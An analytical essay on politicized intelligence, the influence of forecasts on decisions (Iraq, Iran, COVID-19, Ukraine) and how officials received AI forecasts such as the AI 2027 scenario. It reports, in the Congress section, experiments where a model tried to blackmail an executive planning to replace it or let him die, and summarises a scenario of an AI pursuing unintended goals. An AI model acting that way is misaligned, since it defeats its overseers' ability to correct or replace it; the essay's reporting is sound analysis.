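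Direct pressure means intervening to change particular conclusions, by rewarding analysts who comply or threatening those who don't. Indirect pressure means hinting at the answer leaders want. Rovner expects direct pressure when both the commitment and the opposition are strong.

He compares two episodes from the Vietnam War. In 1964, analysts wrote two estimates that challenged the domino theory, the belief that a communist victory in South Vietnam would lead to others across the region. President Lyndon Johnson had not yet made a firm commitment and faced little organised opposition, and his officials ignored the estimates. By 1967 Johnson had committed to a bloody war of attrition that a growing movement opposed. When the CIA concluded that the enemy's forces were much larger than the military claimed, the White House made the agency accept the military's figure.

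Rovner studied six cases and concludes that analysts' distance from policymakers does not explain why intelligence was politicized. British analysts work much more closely with ministers than American analysts do with the White House, but he finds that both governments pressed their agencies to exaggerate the danger from Iraq. If he is right, Kent's remedy would not have protected the American analysts. However, five of his six cases are episodes of politicization, so they can't show how often leaders with a controversial policy and powerful opponents leave analysts alone.

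### The 2002 Iraq estimate

In September 2002, while President George W. Bush's administration was making the case for war with Iraq, senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Analysts usually take months to write such a document, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, they finished this one in weeks. It reached Congress just over a week before the vote to authorise force.

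The analysts judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The key judgments turned out to be wrong. Kerr (2004) reports in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* that the Senate Intelligence Committee found them overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence.

Rovner shows how thin the evidence was. Analysts put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, when no earlier estimate had gone above 100. They based the increase mostly on suspicious activity around chemical plants, and took the upper figure from Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the biological case rested on a source code-named Curveball, whom only one American intelligence officer had met. The CIA thought Iraq wanted 60,000 aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but engineers at the Department of Energy pointed out that the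 tubes had exactly the same dimensions as a rocket casing.

Three days after the estimate reached Congress, the CIA published a public version. Its editors had removed phrases such as "we judge". They also described the dispute over the tubes as one between "most intelligence specialists" and "some", although whole agencies had dissented.

Few of the people deciding on the war read the full document. Congressional aides in charge of the classified copies said that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary, though 22 senators from that time later told a newspaper they had read it all. Neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time, according to an article quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*. Bush received a summary, and National Journal (2006) reports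 that less than a week later he cited the tubes in a speech as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme.

By then Bush had probably made up his mind. In November 2001 he had told the military to begin revising its war plan, and British officials who visited Washington in the summer of 2002 came away believing that he wanted to remove Saddam Hussein by force. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East, later wrote that intelligence on weapons "did not drive" the decision, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *Cherry-picked Intelligence*. The estimate probably had little influence on Bush, though his administration used it heavily. It may have had more influence on members of Congress, who still had to vote.

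Whether pressure produced the errors is harder to determine. Vice President Dick Cheney and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, regularly visited CIA headquarters that summer. An official who attended one of the meetings recalled Libby questioning analysts like a lawyer, asking whether their judgement would change if another report were true, and then if yet another were true as well. After about six of these questions, the official had to stop Libby and explain that the evidence as a whole didn't support his conclusion.

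The Senate committee concluded that policymakers had not tried to influence the findings in these meetings. Pillar thinks such inquiries asked the wrong question. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he says investigators asked analysts whether anyone had coerced them, and naturally they said no. In his experience, pressure comes from the questions leaders keep asking, which lead agencies to spend their time on those subjects. Managers also approve welcome drafts more easily because they want to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome ones.

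But Pillar also doubts that this pressure fundamentally changed the judgements about weapons, though he thinks it changed their wording and emphasis. The timing supports him, since analysts had already concluded in December 2000, before Bush took office, that Iraq had expanded its biological weapons programme. They were relying on Curveball then too. The producers made serious mistakes in this case, so Betts's emphasis on consumers explains only part of what went wrong.

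The clearest direct pressure came after analysts had finished the estimate. Two sceptical Democratic senators obtained the release of passages in which the analysts judged that Saddam was unlikely to sponsor an attack on the United States unless it invaded Iraq. Newspapers reported a split between Bush and his agencies. Rice called the CIA's director, George Tenet, and urged him to "clarify the issue". Tenet then told a reporter there was no inconsistency. He later regretted speaking to the reporter because it made him look partisan.

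This fits Rovner's theory well, since Bush was committed to confronting Iraq and senators were starting to resist. But the analysis was already complete, so the pressure changed how Tenet presented it. Rovner thinks the worst effect came over the following months, when international inspectors' findings cast doubt on the estimate and intelligence managers did not revisit it.

According to a newspaper editorial quoted in beSpacific's *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar said that Bush also did not request an assessment of the consequences of invading until a year after the invasion. The agencies had written one on their own initiative, and forecast a deeply divided society ripe for civil war. Pillar says almost none of that assessment depended on secret information.

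### The 2007 Iran estimate

Five years later, the agencies contradicted Bush. They began the key judgments of a new estimate by stating with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A month earlier, Bush had been warning that the danger from Iran could lead to "World War III", according to Common Dreams' *How an Iran War Was Averted* (2016). Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) says the agencies' opening sentence seemed to undercut both the argument for military action and the administration's campaign for sanctions.

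Bush wrote in his memoir that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Warmonger*, 2010). He asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme.

Democracy Now!'s *What Did Bush Know on Iran* (2007) quotes Bush as saying that he had believed Iran was dangerous before the estimate and still believed it. But he accepted the new finding and told reporters that it was "now part of our government policy", according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”* (2008). If the estimate did restrain him, it was because he would have had to justify an attack to other people who had read it.

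It is far from certain that the estimate constrained Bush. The main evidence is his memoir, and a former president has reason to blame his analysts for something his critics wanted him to do. American forces were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, which gave him other reasons not to start a third war. He may never have been close to ordering an attack.

The administration released the key judgements itself. Bush reasoned that he had based American diplomacy on the agencies' earlier judgements and had to tell the world they had changed. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, an insider's account, describes this reasoning as hard to disagree with. But the public saw only three redacted pages, and the first sentence dominated the coverage. According to a White House briefing archived by The American Presidency Project, the judgements that followed it included only moderate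 confidence that the programme was still halted in mid-2007. The agencies also thought that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons, and that it had stopped mainly because of international pressure. Someone who read these later judgements could have concluded that sanctions were a good idea.

Some critics suspected the analysts of playing politics. A book excerpt, VPM's *The National Intelligence Estimate and its Impact* (2009), suggests that the analysts probably wanted to prevent anyone from using intelligence to justify another war. Analysts can slant an estimate, and Rovner counts this as politicization too in an SMU interview, *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*. But the excerpt offers a motive without evidence that the analysts acted on it, and the insider points out that most critics had never seen the full analysis.

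The case doesn't fit Rovner's theory well. Bush had spoken strongly in public and had plenty of domestic opponents, but the agencies contradicted him and he let them do it publicly. Perhaps he was committed to pressuring Iran but not to a war. Or perhaps the scandal over Iraq had made it too risky to pressure analysts again, in which case the danger of politicization depends partly on how recently a government was caught doing it.

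### The dismissals of 2025

President Donald Trump's second administration removed senior intelligence officials after their organisations produced unwelcome assessments. In April 2025, the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the activities of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. Trump had claimed that the government was directing the gang when he invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members. In May, after the assessment became public, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said that she was working with Trump to end the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence agencies.

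In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials gave "loss of confidence" as the reason. Two months earlier, someone had leaked the agency's preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes "obliterated" it.

The timing doesn't prove that these people lost their jobs because of the assessments. Hegseth removed two other senior officers around the same time as Kruse, and neither had anything to do with the Iran assessment. Gabbard's stated reason is that the analysts were acting politically, which critics also accuse her of doing. But both cases fit Rovner's two conditions, because Trump had made a strong public claim and his opponents were using the agencies' work to attack it.

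The effect on other analysts may not depend much on Hegseth's real reason. An analyst drafting the next assessment of Iran can't know what it was, but she knows what happened to Kruse. If managers already prefer to avoid unwelcome drafts, as Pillar says, they now have a stronger reason to do so.

### A ten-point rise in the risk of war

A leader who privately asks for an analysis has no public reason to distort it. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was in this position in early 1975, when Kissinger was trying to negotiate an agreement between Israel and Egypt. Kissinger had passed on the CIA's judgement that failure would have dire consequences for the region, but Allon was sceptical and wanted his own analysis.

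*An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes what he got. Zvi Lanir ran a research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist who later won a Nobel Prize. They hoped to give leaders something like an aircraft's cockpit, with a dial showing the probability of each event that worried them. A leader could then quickly see which probabilities had changed, or where the experts disagreed with her.

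The team listed 22 such events, including an all-out war with Syria, a change of regime in Saudi Arabia and the end of Iranian oil supplies. Nineteen people took part: intelligence analysts, academics, and ministry staff who didn't work on the issue. They estimated how likely each event was by the end of the year if the talks succeeded and if they failed. They also considered four ways the talks could fail, such as the United States blaming Israel or blaming Egypt. Each interview took about three hours. The report was under 2,000 words and was ready within a week.

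The experts thought the outcome of the talks would make no difference to 12 of the events. For seven, it mattered whether the talks failed but not why, and only three depended on who took the blame. The most serious harm they expected from failure was a higher risk of war. The intelligence analysts had access to secret information, but their answers did not differ systematically from the other experts'.

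When the ministry's director-general saw that failure would raise the probability of war with Syria by 10 points, he said, "That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman were shocked. Israel had lost more than 2,300 soldiers in the 1973 war. If another war were as deadly, a 10-point rise in its probability would mean an expected loss of about 230 lives.

Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments surprised him and made him think harder. So he used the report, and it may have influenced him, though Lanir and Kahneman don't say that it changed Israel's position in the talks.

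The director-general may have been right not to rely on the number, although he gave a bad reason. When Lanir and Kahneman re-examined the report three decades later, they found its central judgements "profoundly flawed". Most of the probabilities were implausibly close to 50 percent. The experts had also said that failed talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of a regime falling in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, even though a war would surely have made those regimes less stable. Lanir and Kahneman conclude that the experts had answered the easier question of whether failed talks would directly cause a regime to fall.

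This evidence is weaker than they suggest. If failure made war 10 percentage points more likely, and war made a regime's fall 20 points more likely, failure would raise the chance of the regime's fall through war by only 2 points. The experts could easily have rounded that to zero. Still, the estimates were too doubtful for Allon to base a negotiating position on them.

The experience reduced Kahneman's faith in decision analysis, because neither reader cared about the numbers. Both researchers still liked the short format and the idea of showing leaders where experts disagreed with them. A forecasting tool could do this by collecting a minister's estimates first, then showing her only the largest disagreements and the reasons for them. To avoid sycophancy, the tool would have to make its forecasts before receiving hers.

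### How a leader could bend an AI tool

A leader who dislikes an AI forecast could look for a different one, much as earlier leaders did with intelligence estimates, and often with less effort. After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA found no evidence that Iraq had been involved. Pentagon officials set up their own unit, which searched the raw intelligence for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda and drew on exiles who wanted to overthrow Saddam. That took staff and months of work, whereas a leader can switch to another company's AI model in seconds, or have her department buy the one whose answers she prefers.

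A leader can also keep asking questions. Libby stopped posing hypotheticals when an official told him to, but a chatbot might have gone along with all of them and then given him the answer he wanted. Suppose a tool puts the risk of a serious AI incident at anywhere from 15 to 40 percent, depending on how someone words the question. Ministers could quote 40 to support a new law or 15 to oppose it, without tampering with the tool. A leader could also fail to ask an important question, as easily as Bush failed to ask about the aftermath of an invasion, unless the tool raised it unprompted.

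Officials can release analysis selectively without any new technology. *Putting analysis and assessment at the heart of government* (Hodgkin and Kelsey, 2024) reports that British departments, including the Treasury, shared their analysis strategically during the COVID-19 pandemic to support their own positions. An office with a private forecasting tool could run 100 forecasts and publish only the five that supported its position.

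The hardest method to detect would be tuning the tool to please officials. An office could, for example, instruct it to always assume the worst about a foreign rival. The same thing can happen without an order. If officials rate the tool's answers and the company trains the next version on those ratings, the tool will drift towards what they like to hear, much as welcome drafts passed more easily through review at the CIA. The company may also depend on the government for contracts. Rovner considered whether agencies that depend on leaders for money and protection give in more easily, and found that domestic politics explained his cases better. But a government can replace a software supplier far more easily than the CIA, so dependence may matter more for the company.

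Supporters can reply that a tool with a public track record is harder to skew for political reasons than a committee of analysts. Anyone could check whether its forecasts had been accurate, and every version could be saved. If it had estimated Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 tons in June and 500 in October, investigators could run both versions on the same evidence to see whether new information or new instructions had caused the change. Investigators of the actual estimates had to ask analysts whether they remembered feeling pressure.

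This is a real advantage, but an average score would hardly reveal one manipulated forecast. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions, and someone pushes a single forecast from 10 to 90 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error on that question rises from 0.01 to 0.81, but the tool's Brier score rises by only 0.0008. As a better safeguard, an independent body could ask an unmodified copy the same important questions and publish the answers. This would work only where the evidence wasn't secret, but if Pillar's experience is typical, a lot of what leaders need to know isn't.

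A good public reputation could also make tampering with the tool more tempting, since its support would carry more weight in an argument. Lamanna (2011) compared the United States with Britain and suggests that less secrecy gives policymakers more incentive to politicize intelligence. If the same is true of AI tools, publishing their forecasts would make tampering easier to catch but also more rewarding.

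Britain relies more on institutions. Its Joint Intelligence Committee presents an agreed assessment that notes any disagreements, and its chair has a guaranteed seat at ministers' National Security Council meetings. After inquiries into the Iraq war, the government made the organisation that supports the committee more independent. Hodgkin and Kelsey point out that domestic policy has no equivalent, and propose a new centre to provide one. Such a centre could run forecasting tools for all departments, so that a minister who wanted a particular answer would not control the tools' instructions or decide which forecasts her colleagues saw.

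## Cases credited with changing a major decision

Bush's claim that the Iran estimate tied his hands is hard to check, but other cases have left better records. The evidence for influence would be very strong if four things were true:

1. The decision-maker held a different view beforehand.
2. She received the analysis before she decided.
3. She gave it as a reason in private records, such as minutes or messages.
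4. Nothing else would have been enough to change the decision.

Private records matter because leaders choose their public reasons to persuade others, as the Bush administration did when it quoted the Iraq estimate. But an official who expects an inquiry may write her private notes with it in mind.

Some real influence would fail this test. A forecast that keeps a minister from abandoning a good plan fails it because her view never changes. A warning also fails if two advisers bring it to her separately and either one would have been enough to change her decision. She would have decided differently if both had stayed silent, but neither adviser made the difference alone.

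### Where to keep the bombers

In the summer of 1951, RAND began studying how well American bombers could strike after an atomic attack. Albert Wohlstetter led the work, which was for the Air Staff, the US Air Force's headquarters. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined the bombers planned for 1956 to 1961. Bases near the Soviet Union put American bombers closer to their targets but also within easier reach of Soviet bombers. The analysts therefore took into account the aircraft that an attack would destroy on the ground, as well as the cost of supplying each base and extending the bombers' range.

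Including the bombers that would be lost in a surprise attack can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose a nearby base for 100 bombers costs $100 million, but only 20 bombers would survive an attack. A distant base for the same number costs $200 million, and 80 would survive. The nearby base is half the price, but it costs $5 million per surviving bomber, compared with $2.5 million at the distant one.

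In the usual account, the Air Force had planned to fight a nuclear war from bases overseas, and the study, by a handful of analysts, persuaded it to keep its bombers in the United States and use the foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

According to RAND, General Hoyt Vandenberg, then the Air Force's chief of staff, asked for faster work on the study in 1952. RAND finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed it extensively throughout the Air Staff and at various commands. Vandenberg's interest gave the study a senior supporter, which the classified prediction market did not have.

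Requests and briefings are evidence of use, but influence is harder to establish. Historians would need Air Force records of what its commanders intended before the briefings and why they changed their minds. The commanders had other reasons to worry about overseas bases. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and the Air Force was already buying the long-range B-52, which depended less on foreign airfields. Either development might have led to the same policy a few years later.

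RAND also has an interest in how people tell its history. In a retrospective, RAND (1996) wrote that "early dramatic successes" had proved it was wise to give its researchers ready access to the Air Force at all levels. RAND staff took part in all of the Air Force's long-range planning. That access probably increased their influence, but it also makes it harder to tell which ideas the officers would have had without them.

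### Britain's change of course in March 2020

Britain's first plan for COVID-19 was mitigation, which meant slowing the virus enough to flatten the epidemic's peak. The alternative, suppression, meant cutting contact between people until each case infected fewer than one other person on average. On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published Report 9, a modelling study that called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". The government advised people to avoid non-essential contact the same day and imposed a lockdown a week later, so the report was widely credited with changing the policy.

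Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, gives the report less credit. In a sworn statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he wrote that it reflected a decision the government had "already fundamentally" made the day before its release. His team shared the report with officials on 16 March and released it to the public at 5pm that day.

Officials had received similar warnings well before then. The journalists Grey and MacAskill report that on 2 March the government's committee of pandemic modellers had warned of more than 500,000 deaths. Ferguson felt policy officials treated such projections as unlikely to come true. On 10 March, he asked officials from Number 10, the prime minister's office, whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

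Later that day, Ferguson emailed Ben Warner, an adviser at Number 10. Lead counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) said at a hearing that Ferguson was extremely keen for the prime minister to see the material, and had sent it because he doubted that his views were getting through the official channel. Ferguson told Warner that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation and decide only later that its consequences were unacceptable, forcing a change of policy in the middle of a national crisis.

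Three days later, the government's scientific advisers held a tense meeting. The first data from systematic hospital monitoring had begun to arrive. Ferguson asked NHS England representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios. They said no, which he had never heard them say on the record before. According to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, a Number 10 official wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in his notepad at the meeting.

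The next day, Johnson, Cummings and a few others met around whiteboards at Number 10. One graph showed more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors if the virus spread without restrictions. On 15 March, Cummings messaged Johnson that the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, supported "Plan B", which meant doing whatever was necessary to stop the NHS collapsing.

Report 9 therefore appeared too late to have caused the change, but the modelling behind it could have contributed to it. On 14 March, Ferguson's team sent Vallance's office slides comparing demand for hospital care under mitigation and suppression. Ferguson believes that senior ministers saw them the next morning. Minutes of an emergency meeting on 16 March, quoted in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), record "the NHS capacity model" as the reason for further action. That could refer to Imperial's work or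 to someone else's.

Imperial's slides may not have been necessary either. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had obtained very similar results, and several European countries had already turned to suppression. But it is much less clear that ministers would have acted when they did if nobody had modelled hospital demand. The minutes recorded only 35 confirmed deaths, 20 more that the government had not yet announced, and 55 patients in intensive care. Those figures don't look like a national emergency unless someone projects their growth, although news from Italy's hospitals might also have alarmed ministers.

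A more accurate model probably wouldn't have helped much. Ferguson says that his team could have made the same points with a simpler model, and that later work with simpler methods gave almost identical results for the UK. Report 9 wrongly assumed that children caught the virus as easily as adults, because the team had no data on infection in children, so it probably exaggerated the benefit of closing schools. This didn't affect the main conclusion, because hospital demand under mitigation exceeded capacity many times over.

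Ministers needed an analysis of suppression more than they needed greater accuracy. Before 13 March, the scientific advisers had discussed when to introduce restrictions only on the assumption that the goal was mitigation. Ferguson hadn't pressed for suppression, partly because he thought scientists shouldn't decide policy and partly because he doubted that the country could sustain it until a vaccine arrived. His colleague Steven Riley argued for suppression in a paper that the modelling committee considered on 11 March, but the main advisory group didn't take it up until 16 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* praises the quality of the scientific advice but says that the government made it less effective by not stating clear objectives.

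Ministers would probably have abandoned mitigation eventually, whatever the modellers did, because hospitals would have filled up, but the timing mattered. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites a modelling estimate that the delay led to about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. If the Imperial slides brought the decision forward by even a day or two, they could have saved many lives.

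### The warnings about Ukraine

When President Joe Biden's advisers met him in October 2021, they were convinced that Russia would attack Ukraine that winter. They relied on satellite images, intercepted messages and local sources, according to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*, which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* recounts that in December the press reported American intelligence that Russia was planning an offensive with an estimated 175,000 troops, possibly as soon as early 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

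Biden's government decided to reveal Russia's plans to invade Ukraine publicly before the attack. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes the aim as deterring the invasion or at least disrupting it. The government could not have done this without intelligence about the plans. Anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite photographs, but the buildup might have been a bluff.

The disclosure is therefore the clearest example of influence among the three cases, although much of the evidence of officials' thinking comes from interviews they gave after events had proved them right. Its effect on the war is less clear. The warnings gave Western governments time to equip and train Ukrainian forces, but they did not prevent the Russian invasion.

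Several European governments heard the same warnings and didn't believe them. French military intelligence concluded in February that a large invasion was unlikely, and the French government dismissed the agency's director a few weeks after the war began, according to The Washington Times (2022). The warnings were correct, so a more accurate forecast couldn't have solved this problem.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the doubters, since allies could receive the American and British conclusions without knowing their sources. Some German officials later said they had discounted the assessments for this reason. That was a reasonable precaution after the failure of the 2002 Iraq estimate.

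The warnings were also wrong about what would happen next. The CIA and Britain's MI6 assumed Russia would take over Ukraine swiftly, according to a Taipei Times (2026) account based on interviews with more than 100 insiders. An error like that can matter as much as missing the invasion. Suppose a shipment of weapons costs a government 1, and is worth 5 if Ukraine holds out but nothing if it falls within days. Sending the weapons makes sense only if Ukraine has at least a 20 percent chance of holding out. A government that correctly expects an invasion but puts that chance at 10 percent won't send them.

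The doubters may have been wrong because they better understood how the war would go. Anyone who expected an invasion to go badly for Russia had good reason to doubt that its president, Vladimir Putin, would order one.

### Why leaders believe some warnings

After a disaster, journalists often report that leaders ignored a warning. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, wondered whether this account was complete. *Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) compares how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations responded to warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It includes warnings from journalists and charities as well as from intelligence analysts and diplomats.

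*Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), the book's opening chapter, treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. A warning can get a leader's attention, change her attitude or lead her to act, and it can fail at any of these points. The French government had clearly heard the American warning in early 2022, so more briefings to get its attention would have been wasted.

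King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) quotes Meyer challenging accounts that blame leaders for being unreceptive or lacking political will. His team found that a warning's success depended on the characteristics of the conflict, the political context and the relationship between the person giving it and the person receiving it. He also suspects that scholars have exaggerated how good the warnings were and underestimated how hard it was for leaders to know whom to believe.

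This puts him closer to Cohen and Levite than to Betts, who thought leaders' resistance was the bigger problem. Suppose analysts warn of war in 100 countries, and war breaks out in 10 of them. Journalists looking back will find an ignored warning before each of the 10 wars. But a leader who had acted on every warning would have acted unnecessarily 90 times. That could still be the right policy if the burden of acting is small compared with the harm of a war, but a leader might understandably not follow it.

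Relationships seem to have mattered in all three cases. The Air Staff had asked RAND for its study. NHS England's answer in March 2020 carried unusual weight because its staff would have had to run the overwhelmed hospitals. American and French leaders each had their own agencies to trust. An AI forecaster starts without any such relationship, and a long public record of accuracy may be the only way to build one.

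It also helps if the leader has a realistic option. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to defend Ukraine, but he could publish intelligence immediately and with few resources. British ministers had been reading frightening projections for nearly two weeks before their advisers presented a serious alternative to the existing plan. By contrast, RAND's study compared options from the start.

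Repeating a warning seems to help less than people might expect. European governments heard the warnings about Ukraine for months, and Ferguson kept telling officials that hundreds of thousands of people could die. In Britain, new evidence from hospitals and a direct answer from the NHS seem to have influenced the decision more than another projection of deaths. If that is typical, a minister who sees the same alarming probability on a screen every morning may soon stop noticing it. This is guesswork from three famous cases, and obscure ones might look different.

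### Which cases people remember

Most stories about influential analysis come from the analysts who did it, such as RAND's account of its early years and Czech Priorities' account of its refugee forecast. Analysts usually don't write about briefings that changed nothing, so a collection of these success stories will make analysis seem to work more often than it does.

But other successes go unreported. A minister who drops a bad idea after reading a forecast has little reason to tell anyone, and a leader who takes good advice may prefer to present it as her own judgement. If a government heeds a warning and prevents a disaster, its precautions can look like a waste of money because nothing happened.

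Forecasts that confirm a leader's plans are easy to dismiss too. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one such forecast in unusual detail. In 2015, Colombia stopped spraying coca crops from the air because of concerns that the chemical caused cancer. A US State Department bureau had to decide how much to spend on destroying the crops by hand and how much to keep in reserve in case spraying resumed. Good Judgment's superforecasters forecast whether Colombia would allow spraying again before August 2018.

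The forecasters thought spraying was unlikely to resume. Richard Glenn, the official in charge, said that the forecasts were useful but had limited effect because the bureau already thought the same. If the forecasts had put the chance high, the bureau would probably have spent less on manual eradication or kept its programmes short, and it had the flexibility to move the money.

This case fails the test of influence because the bureau never changed its mind. By Howard's measure, the forecasts could still have been worth buying, because they might have changed the decision. A study that counted only changed decisions would class the case as a failure and overlook their possible value.

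Researchers could avoid both kinds of bias by starting with 100 major decisions chosen at random instead of with success stories. They could then find out what analysis each leader had received and apply the same test to every decision. Getting the private records would be the hard part. We know so much about a few days in March 2020 because a public inquiry led to the release of more than 7,000 documents from the pandemic, and most government decisions never get such scrutiny.

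## How policymakers received AI forecasts and trend reports

In April 2025, a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about how advanced AI might arrive. The US vice president had read it within weeks. The evidence of what it changed comes mostly from officials' public statements, because no inquiry has released their private notes about it, the way one did for Britain's pandemic decisions.

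The story is about 50 pages long and moves forward month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Lawfare that at each point the team wrote down what it thought was most likely to happen next. An American company automates AI research in 2027, and its systems then improve themselves until they are superintelligent, meaning better, faster and cheaper than the best humans at everything. A Chinese company is close behind. The Americans discover that one of their systems is pursuing goals they didn't give it. In one ending they keep racing and the AI destroys humanity, and in the other they slow down and regain control.

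Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

### The vice president's answer

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said. He worried that if America paused and China didn't, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

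People who hoped the scenario would make leaders more careful disagreed about this answer. One critic in an online discussion thought the scenario had failed completely, because Vance saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. The critic blamed the plot, in which the Chinese AI is never safe and only the American one might be, which makes AI safety and beating China the same goal. Another reader replied that policymakers in Washington had seen every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president would even consider a pause.

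Vance's "I don't know" could be a real change of mind, since a few months earlier he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. But Douthat had asked about an emergency, and someone who dislikes caution in general might still consider stopping in one.

His reason for hesitating is easier to interpret. In the earlier example of two companies that would bear the full loss from a catastrophe, each would pause only if it thought the other was likely enough to pause too. A leader in that position can believe everything a forecaster says about the danger and still race. He would change his mind only if he had evidence about what China would do.

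Other people were also trying to persuade Vance. In May 2026, he said that what he had read of a papal document urging restraint in AI sounded "very profound", according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026). Vance converted to Catholicism, so the Pope may well influence him more than any forecaster does. The Daily Wire's *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision in Interview with Michael Knowles* describes him arguing that America must stay competitive with China while preventing AI from causing social harm.

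### The same ideas in Congress

In June 2025, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members showed an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research, which is the turning point in *AI 2027*.

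Nobody mentions the scenario in the transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP. The members had other sources for these ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, testified that extremely powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Two members brought up Anthropic's own experiments, in which its model tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it, or let him die.

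Much of the discussion of danger turned into advice on how to win the AI race. When Moran asked about automated research, Clark said that nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally blackmails people, so developers had to work on safety "or else, you will lose the race". Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, said that the first country to build superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, wrote that the hearing was progress but complained of "way too much obsession" with beating China.

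A forecast of superintelligence can make a leader more eager to race because it raises the expected benefits as well as the risks. The AI company leader in the earlier example would gain 10 from a safe release and lose 50 from an unsafe one, so she would pause at a risk of 20 percent. Suppose a scenario convinces her that the risk is 20 percent, but also that a safe release would be worth 50. The expected value of going ahead is now 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50, or 30, and she should pause only if the risk is above 50 percent. Two readers could therefore believe the whole scenario and still disagree about whether to slow down, depending on how much they wanted to win.

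Another witness, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, told the committee that America was in two separate races, a commercial one with China and one of "humanity against time" to prepare for superintelligence. He proposed a classified government programme to test for loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the risk.

### When the dates moved

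Kokotajlo later moved his dates back. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was fairly typical of the newspaper coverage. Gary Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the start, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was furious that the authors had sold him what Marcus called "a bill of goods".

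Marcus also claims that the United States has built its "entire national policy" on AI around this fantasy. His evidence is that the White House seemed to follow podcasters who liked the scenario, and that officials' talking points resembled it. He doesn't name a decision that would have been different without it. President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres, more than two months before *AI 2027* came out. Krishnan's complaint suggests he paid attention to the scenario, but not that it changed what he did.

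It's also unclear how far the authors had misled anyone. According to the AI Futures Project, when they published, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AGI would arrive by 2028, and a co-author put the even-chance date at 2030 or 2032. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

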